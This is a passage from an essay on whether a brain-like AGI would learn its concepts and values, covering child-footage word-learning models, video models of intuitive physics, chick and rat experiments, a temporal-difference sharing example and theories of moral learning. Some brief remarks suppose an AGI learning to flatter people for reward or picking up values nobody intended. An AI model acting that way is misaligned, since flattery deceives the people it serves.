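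One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance had occurred together and less alike when they hadn't. Nobody built in the assumption that words name objects or supplied a list of the objects.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's own footage to choose from, so that guessing would score 25%. It scored 61.6% on 22 familiar concepts, such as "crib" and "stairs". When they shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched what the child was seeing, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test.

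The model did much worse on clean photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background. It scored 34.7%, while CLIP scored 99.4%. Much of what the model had learned about balls, for example, was specific to the balls in one child's home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement says that the model performed comparably to CLIP on new images from outside the recordings, but the two scores were close only on frames from the child's footage.

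*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the exercise with about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from three children, training separate models on each child's data. Each child's recordings were enough for networks to learn what some words refer to, and the choice of recordings mattered more than the design of the network.

More footage helps. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours from 48 children, and their best model scored 81.6% on photographs of 60 common objects. However, the part of that model that processes images had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Models whose image-processing part had trained only on children's footage still beat chance but scored far lower at every amount of data.

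Most of what the children heard was also of little use for learning nouns. Only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the matching frame, according to an automated estimate. Training the best model on only those utterances raised its score to 88.8%. A toddler who follows a speaker's gaze may be able to pick out these moments herself, whereas another AI system picked them out for the model.

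Frank and colleagues also compared the models' progress with children's. At age one, children know few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the models. During their second year, they improve much faster than the models. Better attention, memory, social understanding or vision could explain this. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn to see well enough for the task or partly inherit the ability.

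These experiments make it hard to argue that a child needs a built-in list of nouns, or even a built-in assumption that words name objects, to start learning words. They give much less support to the claim that a general-purpose network can learn to see as a child does from the same visual experience. Choosing the right picture of a ball also requires only a limited concept of a ball, which need not include a child's expectation that the ball still exists after it rolls under the sofa.

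### Can a network learn that hidden objects still exist?

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others think some expectations about objects come from core knowledge, a small set of ancient mental systems for dealing with things like objects, numbers, space and other agents. These systems are innate or develop very early. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backward like a drawbridge toward a box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the hidden box. They apparently expected the box to still be there, although they could barely handle objects.

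Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this method for a network called V-JEPA. It learns by predicting its own learned summary of the missing parts of videos, rather than the exact pixels. The researchers showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and measured how far its predictions were from what happened next. They counted the network as correct on a pair if its error was larger for the impossible video.

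V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on one benchmark, and 66% and 62% on two others. Untrained networks scored close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every property in the first benchmark. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

But the model did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity (that one object can't pass through another) or on collisions. The researchers also chose whichever length of preceding video gave the best score for each property. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test with more realistic scenes. V-JEPA trained on 472 hours of footage from three children scored 50%, the same as guessing. The 128-hour model from the earlier study scored 54%, a successor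 trained on more than a million hours of video scored 52%, and people scored 96%.

Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics partly by acting on things, which head-camera footage doesn't capture. The footage also covers only a small part of what a child sees. So their result counts against this network trained on this footage, but doesn't show that children couldn't learn the same things from experience.

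High benchmark scores can mislead too. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, by hiding a moving ball while leaving most of the scene visible. They then checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball or without it. For one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball vanished, and in none about a quarter of a second later. Yet that same version scored 84.2% on the benchmark where the original V-JEPA scored 98%.

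However, 3,000 more training steps on simple animations of balls entering boxes were enough to raise the model's rate of predicting a ball inside the closed box from 5% to 100%. Similar training without any boxes raised the benchmark score just as much, so a good score isn't much evidence that a model has learned that hidden objects persist. A network can learn object permanence, but it may need training that rewards keeping track of objects it can't see.

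### Building in a method instead of a concept

The most promising model trained on children's footage gets more help from its design. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that was given one frame of video and a random 10% of the patches in a frame from a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the later frame. Since the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the patches mainly show how things have moved.

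To find an object, the researchers pretend to move one small patch of the picture and see which other parts the network predicts will move with it. If it predicts that nudging the handle will move the whole cup but not the table, the cup is one object. They measure motion and depth in similar ways.

A model trained on 868 hours of footage from 34 children was more than 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It also scored close to 100% on most of a set of short tests in which a hand moves one or two objects, while V-JEPA 2 trained on children's footage did not. A version of the model trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well. The tests could not assess object permanence because the model looks at only two frames at a time.

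Aw and colleagues call their view "architectural nativism". On this view, the learning algorithm, the network's structure and the programs for querying it are innate, while the network's knowledge of the world is learned. They see their results as a challenge to the idea that babies have many innate concepts.

But a program that treats whatever moves together as one object already contains much of what Spelke means by a concept of an object. The network learned which things move together, but the researchers supplied the idea of using that to pick out objects. The network also did substantially worse when they trained it with a more even split of visible patches between the two frames, so the bias built into its training mattered.

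### Newborn chicks

Babies see thousands of objects before anyone can test them, and researchers may not raise a child in an empty room to prevent this. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that newborn primates, rats and pigeons need a parent, whose presence gives them visual experience. A chick can grow up alone from hatching, so researchers can control everything it sees.

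*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* tested whether chicks raised in strictly controlled chambers recognized objects from new angles. The researchers then rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded the view of a virtual animal moving around inside, and trained networks on those images. The networks also learned to recognize objects from new angles. This comparison is fairer than most because the chicks and networks had nearly the same visual experience. But the researchers read out the networks' answers with a classifier trained on labeled test images, while the chicks received no labels.

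What a chick sees also affects whether it can recognize objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, each chick grew up with a single virtual object, either with normal surfaces or as a line drawing. Chicks raised with normal surfaces recognized their object, but those raised with line drawings did not. Learning would explain this, but so would an innate mechanism that needs normal input to develop properly.

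Other experiments with chicks support the nativists. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 2011 that inexperienced chicks searched for a hidden object behind a screen big enough to conceal it rather than one that was too small. If the chicks had no chance to learn this, some knowledge of hidden objects is innate, at least in chickens. Byrnes would ask which part of the brain was responsible, and the experiment can't show that.

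### When cortex changes jobs

If different areas of cortex run the same learning algorithm, an area that loses its usual input should be able to learn something else. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur tested this in ferrets in 2000 by redirecting nerves from the eye to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets responded to the signals as light rather than sound. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that in people blind from birth, parts of the cortex that normally handle vision respond to spoken language.

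This is some of the best evidence for uniformity, because it is hard to see why evolution would have prepared visual cortex to process sentences. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis nevertheless think that this kind of plasticity has limits. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), they argue that many concepts, in many areas of thought, are either innate or acquired by mechanisms specialized for learning them. Their evidence comes from infants, animals, human universals and the organization of the brain, so their argument would hold even if every rule of grammar were learned.

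Bradford Mahon and colleagues found in 2009 that areas of visual cortex that respond differently to animals and tools in sighted people show a similar division in people blind from birth. The areas may have innate specialties, or they may have different connections to the rest of the brain, such as to regions that control the hands. If those connections are innate, they would bias what each area learns without supplying the concept of a tool.

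### What a concept is, and where it is

Predicting that a learner will have a concept is different from predicting where in its network the concept will be. Reading shows that even learned knowledge can have a roughly predictable location. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so evolution can't have given anyone a concept of the letter A. Yet written words activate roughly the same patch of cortex in most readers, probably because of how that patch is connected.

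The exact location of a learned concept is harder to predict. Byrnes notes that evolution would have favored a desire for many descendants, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent that idea, and some people never acquire it. Artificial networks have the same problem. Two copies of a word-learning model that start from different random weights can both learn "ball", but the numbers that represent it in one copy will generally mean nothing in the other. This makes it difficult to attach a built-in reward to a learned concept, even one that every copy is sure to learn.

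Programmers could therefore be confident that a brain-like AGI working with physical things would learn that objects persist, even if they had no idea where to find that knowledge in the system. They could be less confident about its concept of harm or fairness, because the boundaries of those concepts can be drawn in more ways that fit the world.

### How far the inference goes

The success of language models is, on its own, only modest evidence that concepts other than grammar are learned too. It removes a famous reason for thinking that the cortex must contain innate knowledge, but grammar differs from other concepts in too many ways to represent them all. More useful, direct evidence comes from networks that can learn to label familiar objects from a child's experience and, with a suitable design, can learn some simple physics. No network trained on a child's experience has yet matched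 a child's ability to see, remember and anticipate things.

We can reasonably expect a brain-like AGI to learn most of its concepts, even if human babies are born with a few, because programmers could give it more experience than a child gets or build in some help, as with grammar. Recent and abstract concepts are especially likely to be learned. Almost nobody thinks the concept of Alzheimer's disease is innate, for example. However, the philosopher Jerry Fodor once argued that nearly all simple concepts must be innate, because a learner can't test a hypothesis about doorknobs without already having the concept of a doorknob. Neural networks seem to avoid this problem because they learn by adjusting their weights, without stating a hypothesis.

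It is harder to show that the idea of another mind is learned. None of the experiments with children's footage tested whether a network could learn that people have feelings and intentions, and core knowledge may include some of the beginnings of that idea. An AGI might well learn it from text and video anyway, because it would need the idea to predict what people do.

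## Does learning a concept settle how an agent values it?

An AGI that predicts people well will know a great deal about what pleases and hurts them, but a good con artist knows this too. Whether such knowledge would make a brain-like AGI care about anyone depends on how it comes to want things. In Byrnes's picture, it learns what to want from a different signal than the one it learns facts from.

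### What corrects a belief, and what corrects a desire

An agent improves its world-model through prediction errors, the differences between what it expected and what happened. A child who thinks English forms questions by moving the first auxiliary will expect sentences that nobody says and be surprised by the ones people do say. Language models learn in much the same way, since training adjusts their weights when they predict a word badly. The corrections come from the world, so two learners with enough experience of the same language tend to learn similar grammars.

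Prediction errors don't correct desires. Suppose an agent expects its companion to smile when it shares some food, but has no interest in smiles. The companion smiles as predicted, so the agent has no error to learn from. More observation can make it better at predicting smiles, but won't make it want them. The philosopher David Hume made the related point that statements about what is the case don't by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. A moral realist can answer that some desires are mistaken as a matter of fact. Even then, an agent that learned such a fact would still need something to make it act on it.

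In Byrnes's account, how an agent values a concept depends on valence, which is roughly the brain's judgment of how good or bad a thought is. In *Valence & Normativity*, he calls valence "the very substance out of which all normativity is built".

A value function estimates future reward and learns from its errors when the reward that arrives is larger or smaller than the estimate. But the reward function supplies that correction, and nothing the agent observes can show that the reward function itself is mistaken. If programmers came to regret rewarding smiles, the agent would go on learning to seek them until somebody changed the code.

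Some theorists doubt that minds need two signals. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive science, the brain's basic task is to minimize prediction error, either by revising its expectations or by acting to make them come true. In the purest version of this view, wanting food is something like expecting to eat and then making it happen. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that the theory faces a dilemma between positing few kinds of mental state and explaining agency fully. A version that separates beliefs from desires comes to resemble reinforcement learning. One reason to separate them is that an animal that hasn't eaten for days doesn't simply stop expecting food. Something must protect this "expectation" from correction, and whatever protects it functions as a desire.

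Facts change what people want. For example, someone who hears that a restaurant has rats no longer wants to eat there. *We Don't Know Our Own Values* goes further and describes people as learning about their own values, with reward linking facts to values. A commenter objected that "learning about" something implies a fact that our beliefs gradually approach, and doubted that desires converge on anything like that. The restaurant example doesn't require such a fact, because the diner wanted to stay healthy all along and only learned what might make her ill.

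Wants also affect beliefs, as Byrnes discusses in *Valence & Beliefs*. Motivated reasoning is a familiar example. Agents also investigate what interests them, so agents with different rewards would probably learn different things. But two agents can know exactly the same things about an action and still make opposite choices, as a short calculation shows.

### Sharing food

One standard way to train a value function is temporal-difference learning. After each step, the agent updates its estimate with this rule:

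V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in and s′ is the one that followed. V(s) is the agent's estimate of the reward from s onward, and r is the reward it received moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V(s).

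The expression in brackets is the error. After taking a step, the agent can better estimate the value of s by adding the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for s′. It then moves V(s) toward that total. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says that this sort of training tends to make the value function approximate the reward function, though the two will differ in unfamiliar situations.

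Two agents each find some food and can keep it or share it with a companion. Keeping it has a value of 0 because it brings no further reward. If an agent shares, the companion smiles, and then the agent goes without the food, which has a reward of −1. Later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9. Both agents know all of this. They differ only in their reward functions, which give one agent nothing for a smile and the other +3.

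The value of sharing is the reward for the smile plus the discounted cost of losing the food:

- With no smile reward, sharing is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so the agent keeps the food.
- With a smile reward of +3, sharing is worth 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = 2.1, so the agent shares it.

The agents need practice to arrive at these numbers. Suppose all their estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5. When the agent with no smile reward first shares and sees the smile, its estimate for sharing stays at 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0. Losing the food then lowers its estimate for the moment of the smile to −0.5. The next time it shares, that lower estimate reduces its estimate for sharing to 0 + 0.5[0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 0] = −0.225.

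For the agent with the smile reward, the first update to the value of sharing is 0 + 0.5[3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 1.5. The second is 1.5 + 0.5[3 + 0.9 × (−0.5) − 1.5] = 2.025.

| | Value of sharing, no smile reward | Value of sharing, smile reward of +3 | Value of the moment of the smile, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sharing once | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| After sharing twice | −0.225 | 2.025 | −0.75 |
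| In the long run | −0.9 | 2.1 | −1 |

Both agents would answer every question about sharing correctly. They both predict that sharing will make the recipient smile and leave the giver with less, but only one of them shares.

In the last column, the moment of the smile has a value of −1 even for the agent that shares in order to get smiles. This is because a value function counts only future reward, and the reward for the smile has already arrived by then. Someone who read the agent's values directly from this number would wrongly conclude that it dislikes smiles.

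How an agent values sharing depends on its experience as well as its reward function. Suppose another agent has the same +3 reward for smiles but grows up among companions who never smile. When it shares, it gets a blank look and loses its food, so it learns that sharing is worth −0.9, just like the agent with no smile reward. It might also never learn that others would smile. Its estimate for sharing falls below zero after the second attempt, so if it always chose the option that looked better, it would stop sharing before it met anyone friendlier.

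The rule also applies to an agent that learns a great deal but gets no rewards. If r is always 0 and every estimate starts at 0, everything in the brackets is 0, so the estimates never change. The agent could read every novel about generosity, and its value function would still assign the same value to sharing and keeping.

The example shows that fully understanding sharing doesn't determine whether an agent will want to share. It isn't evidence of how likely a brain-like AGI is to be indifferent to people, because it is tiny and I chose the rewards to make the point.

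### The rats and the salt lever

Under this rule, an estimate changes only after the agent experiences something new. Real animals can sometimes do better. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber with metal levers that came out of the walls. After one lever appeared with a sound, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.

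The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without delivering anything. The rats went to the salt lever as soon as it appeared, and within seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They didn't become any keener on the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing.

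More than 80% of the rats also responded to the salt lever with the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show when something tastes good. They did all this before tasting salt in their new condition. When the researchers later gave them the salt water, they mostly seemed to like it. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again in the meantime.

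Under the simple rule, the rats should instead have kept avoiding the salt lever until they had tasted the salt, found it pleasant and revised their estimate over several trials. Their estimate for the lever was low, and nothing had happened since to raise it. Counting the rat's bodily condition as part of the situation s doesn't correct the prediction, because "salt lever while short of salt" would be a new situation in which the rat had never received a reward, and the closest familiar situation was very unpleasant.

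Robinson and Berridge's explanation is that the rats remembered both the salty taste the lever predicted and how bad it had been. When the lever reappeared, their brains recalculated its appeal from this memory and their current need for salt. The researchers describe this with a formula that adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa) to the learned reward. Normally κ is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the lever is as unpleasant as before. When the rat needs salt, κ is much larger. If the learned reward were −1, a κ of 7.4 would add about 2 and raise it to about +1. The formula describes the change but doesn't explain why κ should rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever.

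The same rats wanted opposite things two days apart, though their knowledge of what the lever predicted hadn't changed. They had learned about the lever but had no opportunity to learn that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, so an innate mechanism must have supplied that link.

The experiment was small, and the researchers acknowledge that learning to like the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. Rats also can't revalue everything instantly. In other experiments, rats newly short of salt did not repeat an action that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived of it. Byrnes compares the two kinds of result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a cue for salt can become attractive in itself, whereas deciding what to do relies on memories of how good the outcome was before.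 Later work described in *Context-driven Salt Seeking Test (Rats)* (2018) found that the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, plays an important role when cues lead rats to seek salt.

### Could values come straight from language?

People don't need a bodily drive like salt appetite to learn about justice, so language might lead more directly to values for abstract ideas like this. Beren Millidge makes the best case for this view in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), where he argues that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, which people absorb from their culture in much the way that language models learn from text.

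A child hears people praise honesty and condemn cheating, and she learns to predict what they will call good. These ideas become prominent in her world-model because parents repeat the lessons and people often talk about who has behaved badly. A neural network represents each concept as a list of numbers, and concepts that often occur together come to have similar lists. Millidge thinks something similar happens in the brain, and that liking then spreads between concepts with similar representations. If the child likes one idea and keeps hearing a second mentioned alongside it, the second starts to seem good too, even if the two have no logical connection. He uses this to explain why people's opinions on separate political issues are correlated, and why mindless repetition works as propaganda.

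Millidge thought he saw the same thing in ChatGPT, which at the time would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI's human raters had given feedback on songs about either man, and guessed that the model had extended a more general political preference to such songs. This is plausible, but he couldn't check because OpenAI keeps the feedback data confidential.

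According to Millidge, learned concepts guide people mostly when their basic needs are met. Hunger drives a person to look for food, but her basic drives give her little direction when she is well fed and has a free evening. She then falls back on her culture's idea of what she should do, such as being a good friend. That idea can affect her behavior in two ways. She can use her world-model to imagine what a good friend would do and then do it, with no reward involved. Or her cortex can signal the brain's reward areas when she acts like a good friend, so that being one becomes rewarding in itself.

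If this is right, an AGI trained on human writing would learn human value concepts, and its programmers wouldn't have to copy the drives in the brainstem. Millidge says this is perhaps his strongest disagreement with Byrnes, who thinks those drives are the key to understanding human values. Millidge also sees an advantage in leaving them out, because human drives conflict with the values people profess about as often as they support them. An AGI without those drives might act on the values people profess rather than behave as people do.

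Millidge warns that much of this is speculative and that many details are almost certainly wrong. He is surely right that people need learned concepts to hold many of their values. Nobody could care about academic freedom, for example, without learning what it is.

But reward is still essential to his account. He says that value concepts are "not yet loaded with valence" except through their associations with other concepts that are. Words like "right" and "good" can pass on their appeal only if they already have some, and hearing words used together can't create that initial appeal. In his account, it comes from a learned model of reward.

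Millidge expects that forming accurate concepts of human values will be the easiest part of AI alignment and will mostly happen by default as models improve. He is much less certain that reinforcement learning can make an agent pursue those concepts. The argument from learned language to learned values needs both steps, but the success of language models is good evidence only for the first.

A brain-like AGI might get around this problem by imagining what a good friend would do and then doing it, but something would have to make it ask that question and care about the answer. The approach works to some extent in language models, whose predictions directly become their behavior. But a model that understands kindness can also use that understanding to write a convincing villain, as Millidge points out in a footnote. Its prompt and later training influence which character it plays.

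### Why would an agent care what it is told?

Language might instead matter because it lets people explain what they want. LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He points out that people have always created agents with human-level intelligence by having children, whose values may differ from their parents' and whom parents can't fully control. Parents still pass on subtle norms and goals, relying heavily on language.

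His main argument treats alignment as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf:

1. The human is the principal and the AI system is the agent.
2. Such problems come from one party knowing something the other doesn't, more than from conflicting aims. In a standard economic model, a principal with complete information can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal wants, even if their aims conflict.
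3. Language can transfer information as precisely as anyone likes, because people can combine words into indefinitely many new phrases.
4. Complex cases of alignment therefore require language.

LaCroix also shows that agreement about aims isn't enough for success. If one player picks a number and both win a prize when the other guesses it, their aims match perfectly, but the guesser will probably fail. Watching someone's behavior is a poor substitute for asking, because many aims could explain the same actions.

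These are good reasons to want an AGI that understands what people tell it. But in both of LaCroix's examples, the agent already wants something. The guesser uses the information because it wants the prize. A contract works because the agent wants the reward or wants to avoid the penalty, and the agent needn't share the principal's aims. LaCroix himself says it should be obvious that language isn't sufficient for alignment. People can use language to tell an agent precisely what they want, but the agent needs some other reason to care.

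Telling an agent something may change its behavior because the information concerns something the agent already wants. Suppose someone tells the agent with no smile reward that sharing will bring it a reward of +2 from its companion, one step after it loses the food. If the agent believes this and plans ahead, with rewards discounted by 0.9 per step, sharing is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 2 = 0.72. The agent will now share, although nobody has changed its reward function. It will stop as soon as it learns that the companion is moving away. If someone had told it only that sharing is good, it would have learned something about how people use the word "good", and sharing would still have been worth −0.9.

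Many human decisions based on advice seem to work like this. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. He calls this a kind of goal misgeneralization, since the drug would be rewarding if they took it. Someone who has never tried it may know about addiction only from other people. Their warning affects her because she already cares about her health, family or freedom and learns from it what the drug would do to them.

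An agent might also care about the speaker. A child who wants her mother's approval has a reason to be honest when her mother praises honesty, even if honesty brings her nothing else. Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive for approval, and that they get some of the reward of approval just by imagining how they look to others. If he is right, much of what Millidge attributes to culture depends on a drive that makes people receptive to culture. But people might instead learn to want approval because it so often leads to food and comfort. This learning would still begin with built-in rewards, though it would require fewer of them.

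### What "learned" leaves open

A brain-like AGI could learn values that nobody meant to teach it. The agent with the smile reward learned to share from companions who may not have meant to teach it anything, and it would learn to flatter them just as readily if flattery made them smile. Deliberate teaching can also produce the wrong lesson. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may learn to share only when they are watching.

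Learned values needn't be arbitrary either. If the agent with the smile reward began with a far too high estimate of 10 for sharing, it would still settle on 2.1 with enough practice, because its reward function and its companions' behavior determine that value. In a richer world, many different lessons could fit the same rewards, so the outcome could be much harder to predict, but that wouldn't make the values arbitrary.

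Innate drives can still influence how an agent values a concept it has learned, as Byrnes's imaginary songbird and the rats' appetite for salt both illustrate. In an AGI, the programmers' reward function would take the place of these drives. Programmers who raised an AGI like a child but didn't give it a child's drives would have little reason to expect it to develop a child's values. They couldn't rely on the drives alone either, because an agent built to enjoy smiles may still learn to keep its food to itself if nobody ever smiles at it.

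## Do humans learn moral values the way they learn a language?

Humans are the only known brain-like learners with moral values, so children offer the best evidence about how such a learner acquires them. Some philosophers and psychologists think that morality resembles language as Chomsky describes it. They believe that every child is born with an unconscious moral grammar, and that growing up in a particular society only fills in the details. If they are right, programmers could raise a brain-like AGI exactly like a child, and it could still learn different moral lessons because it lacked that grammar.

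### A moral grammar

The political philosopher John Rawls suggested the comparison in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Rawls thought our sense of justice might depend on principles that are just as hard to state. Gilbert Harman, Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail developed the idea, and Hauser, Young and Cushman made it into a research program in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*. They distinguish expressed knowledge, which people can put into words, from operative knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. A baseball player who runs to where a fly ball will land has operative knowledge of its path, even if she couldn't write down the equation.

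The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg traced children's moral development mainly through the reasons children gave for their judgments. Hauser and colleagues compare this to studying a child's grammar by asking her why she can say "Frank is there" but not "Where Frank's?", when she follows the rule without knowing what it is.

Adults often struggle to explain their moral judgments. In a standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think a bystander may turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Far fewer think he may push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, although the numbers are the same, and many can't say why. Mikhail proposes that people unconsciously break an action down into its parts, as they do with a sentence. On his account, they judge the cases differently because the death on the side track is a side effect of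 saving the five, while pushing the man uses his body as a means of saving them.

The argument that this grammar is innate follows Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. By the age of three or four, children say that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pajamas to school would then be fine. They also take some account of whether a person caused harm on purpose. Yet parents scold children for all sorts of misbehavior in much the same words and rarely explain these distinctions. Dwyer and Mikhail conclude that something innate must supply them.

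People could share a universal moral grammar and still have different moralities. In one version of Chomsky's theory, children are born with principles that apply to every language and parameters that experience sets like switches. Similarly, an innate moral principle might forbid killing members of the group, while experience determines who belongs to it. Hauser and colleagues say their analogy doesn't depend on this version of the theory. They also point out that innate principles make a language easier to learn by ruling out other possible languages. If morality works the same way, there should be moral systems that no child could acquire, though researchers couldn't test this by raising children in one.

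### How thin is a child's moral education?

The argument is weaker for morality than for grammar, because parents rarely correct a toddler's grammar but correct her behavior all day. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks people learn their morality, stresses how much emotion these corrections involve. Parents punish a child, withdraw their affection, or point out that she has made her sister cry. The child feels bad about what she did, and in time feels bad at the thought of doing it.

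Prinz can also explain why children distinguish hitting from wearing pajamas. Parents tend to talk about the victim's feelings when a child hurts someone, and about rules or good order when she breaks a convention. Children's lessons about the two therefore differ more than Dwyer assumes.

He also doubts that there are enough moral universals for a grammar to explain. Nearly every society forbids murder, but societies have disagreed about whether killing slaves, infants or heretics counts as murder. They agree on little more than that people shouldn't kill members of their own group without a good reason. A society without that rule wouldn't last long, so people could discover the rule without a genetic predisposition to it.

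Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, describes children as apprentices. Adults tell them stories about heroes and villains, give them chores, referee their games and let them overhear gossip. He also notes that moral judgment is open to argument in a way that grammar is not. No argument will make "Him loves her" sound right to an English speaker, but people do change their minds about eating meat.

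The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that children learn much of their ability to think in terms of norms, just as they learn to read. In her account, the relevant genetic inheritance is more general, including a tendency to pay attention to other people and to find their responses rewarding.

These replies show that a child has far more moral evidence than nativists assume, but they do not show that general-purpose learning could produce an adult's morality from this evidence. To show that, researchers would need something like the grammar experiments, in which they trained a network on as much language as a child hears and tested what it had learned. It would be much harder to record a child's moral education than the language the child hears.

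Genes also play a large part in these replies. Prinz describes a child who dislikes it when her parents withdraw their affection, and Heyes describes one who finds people rewarding. In both accounts, children need something like social instincts before anyone can teach them morality.

### Learning a rule from a few scoldings

Even a well-taught child has to work out how far each rule extends. Suppose a father scolds his daughter for putting a ball on the stairs. He might be forbidding only the act of putting things there, or he might be forbidding the outcome, in which case she would also break the rule by leaving a ball her brother had dropped there. People usually think moral rules are about acts. For example, they think it is worse to drown someone than to let him drown. Nativists have counted this distinction among those an innate grammar would explain.

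The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues, including Kumar, argued in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children could learn moral rules using the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. A child who hears "fep" three times, each time for a Dalmatian, should guess that it means "Dalmatian", because if it meant "dog", she would probably have heard it used for other breeds too.

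The stairs make a small enough example to calculate. Suppose that only four objects ever end up there: a ball, a block, a cup and a shoe. The girl can break the narrow rule, about acts, in four ways. She can break the wide rule, about outcomes, in eight ways, because she could also leave any of the four objects where someone else had put it. Treat each scolding as a random draw from the ways to break the father's rule. The calculation then goes as follows:

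1. If the rule is narrow, the chance that he scolds her for putting the ball there, and not for some other violation, is 1/4.
2. If the rule is wide, the chance is only 1/8.
3. To find the likelihood of several scoldings, multiply the chances together.
4. If she considered the rules equally probable at first, the new probability of the narrow rule is its likelihood divided by the sum of both likelihoods.

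| Scoldings, all for acts | Likelihood under the narrow rule | Likelihood under the wide rule | Probability that the rule is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 67% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 80% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 89% |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/4,096 | 94% |

Each scolding is consistent with both rules but twice as likely under the narrow one. Even a girl who began by thinking the wide rule nine times as probable as the narrow one would favor the narrow rule after four scoldings. A single scolding for leaving the shoe would rule out the narrow rule.

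The same reasoning could help with Chomsky's puzzle about sentences that people never say. If nobody ever asks "What will Selim sell his car and?", a grammar that forbids the question predicts what a child hears slightly better than one that allows it.

In the experiments, participants learned an unfamiliar rule from examples of people breaking it. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes examples in which someone did something that caused a particular outcome. Participants generalized the rule to other actions with similar outcomes, but they didn't think someone broke it by merely failing to prevent such an outcome.

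Ayars and Nichols (2017) found in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example. This is only limited support for the size principle, because in the stairs example one scolding makes the narrow rule only twice as probable as the wide one. The ratio would be higher if there were many more ways to allow an outcome than to cause it, but participants may simply have expected a rule about acts from the start.

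An innate bias would explain that expectation, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people could have learned it, because most of the rules they come across are about acts. They would then have formed what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, here a belief about what rules are usually like. For example, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found a single color in each can guess the color of a whole new bag after seeing one marble from it. It is hard to tell from experiments on adults whether they were born with a bias or learned it in childhood.

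The calculation also depends on whether the scoldings are a fair sample. A father is more likely to notice his daughter putting a cup on the stairs than walking past one. Suppose his rule is wide, but nine out of ten of his scoldings are for acts. Three scoldings for acts then make the narrow rule only about 1.4 times as probable as the wide one, instead of eight times. To avoid learning the wrong rule, she would have to account for what her father tends to miss.

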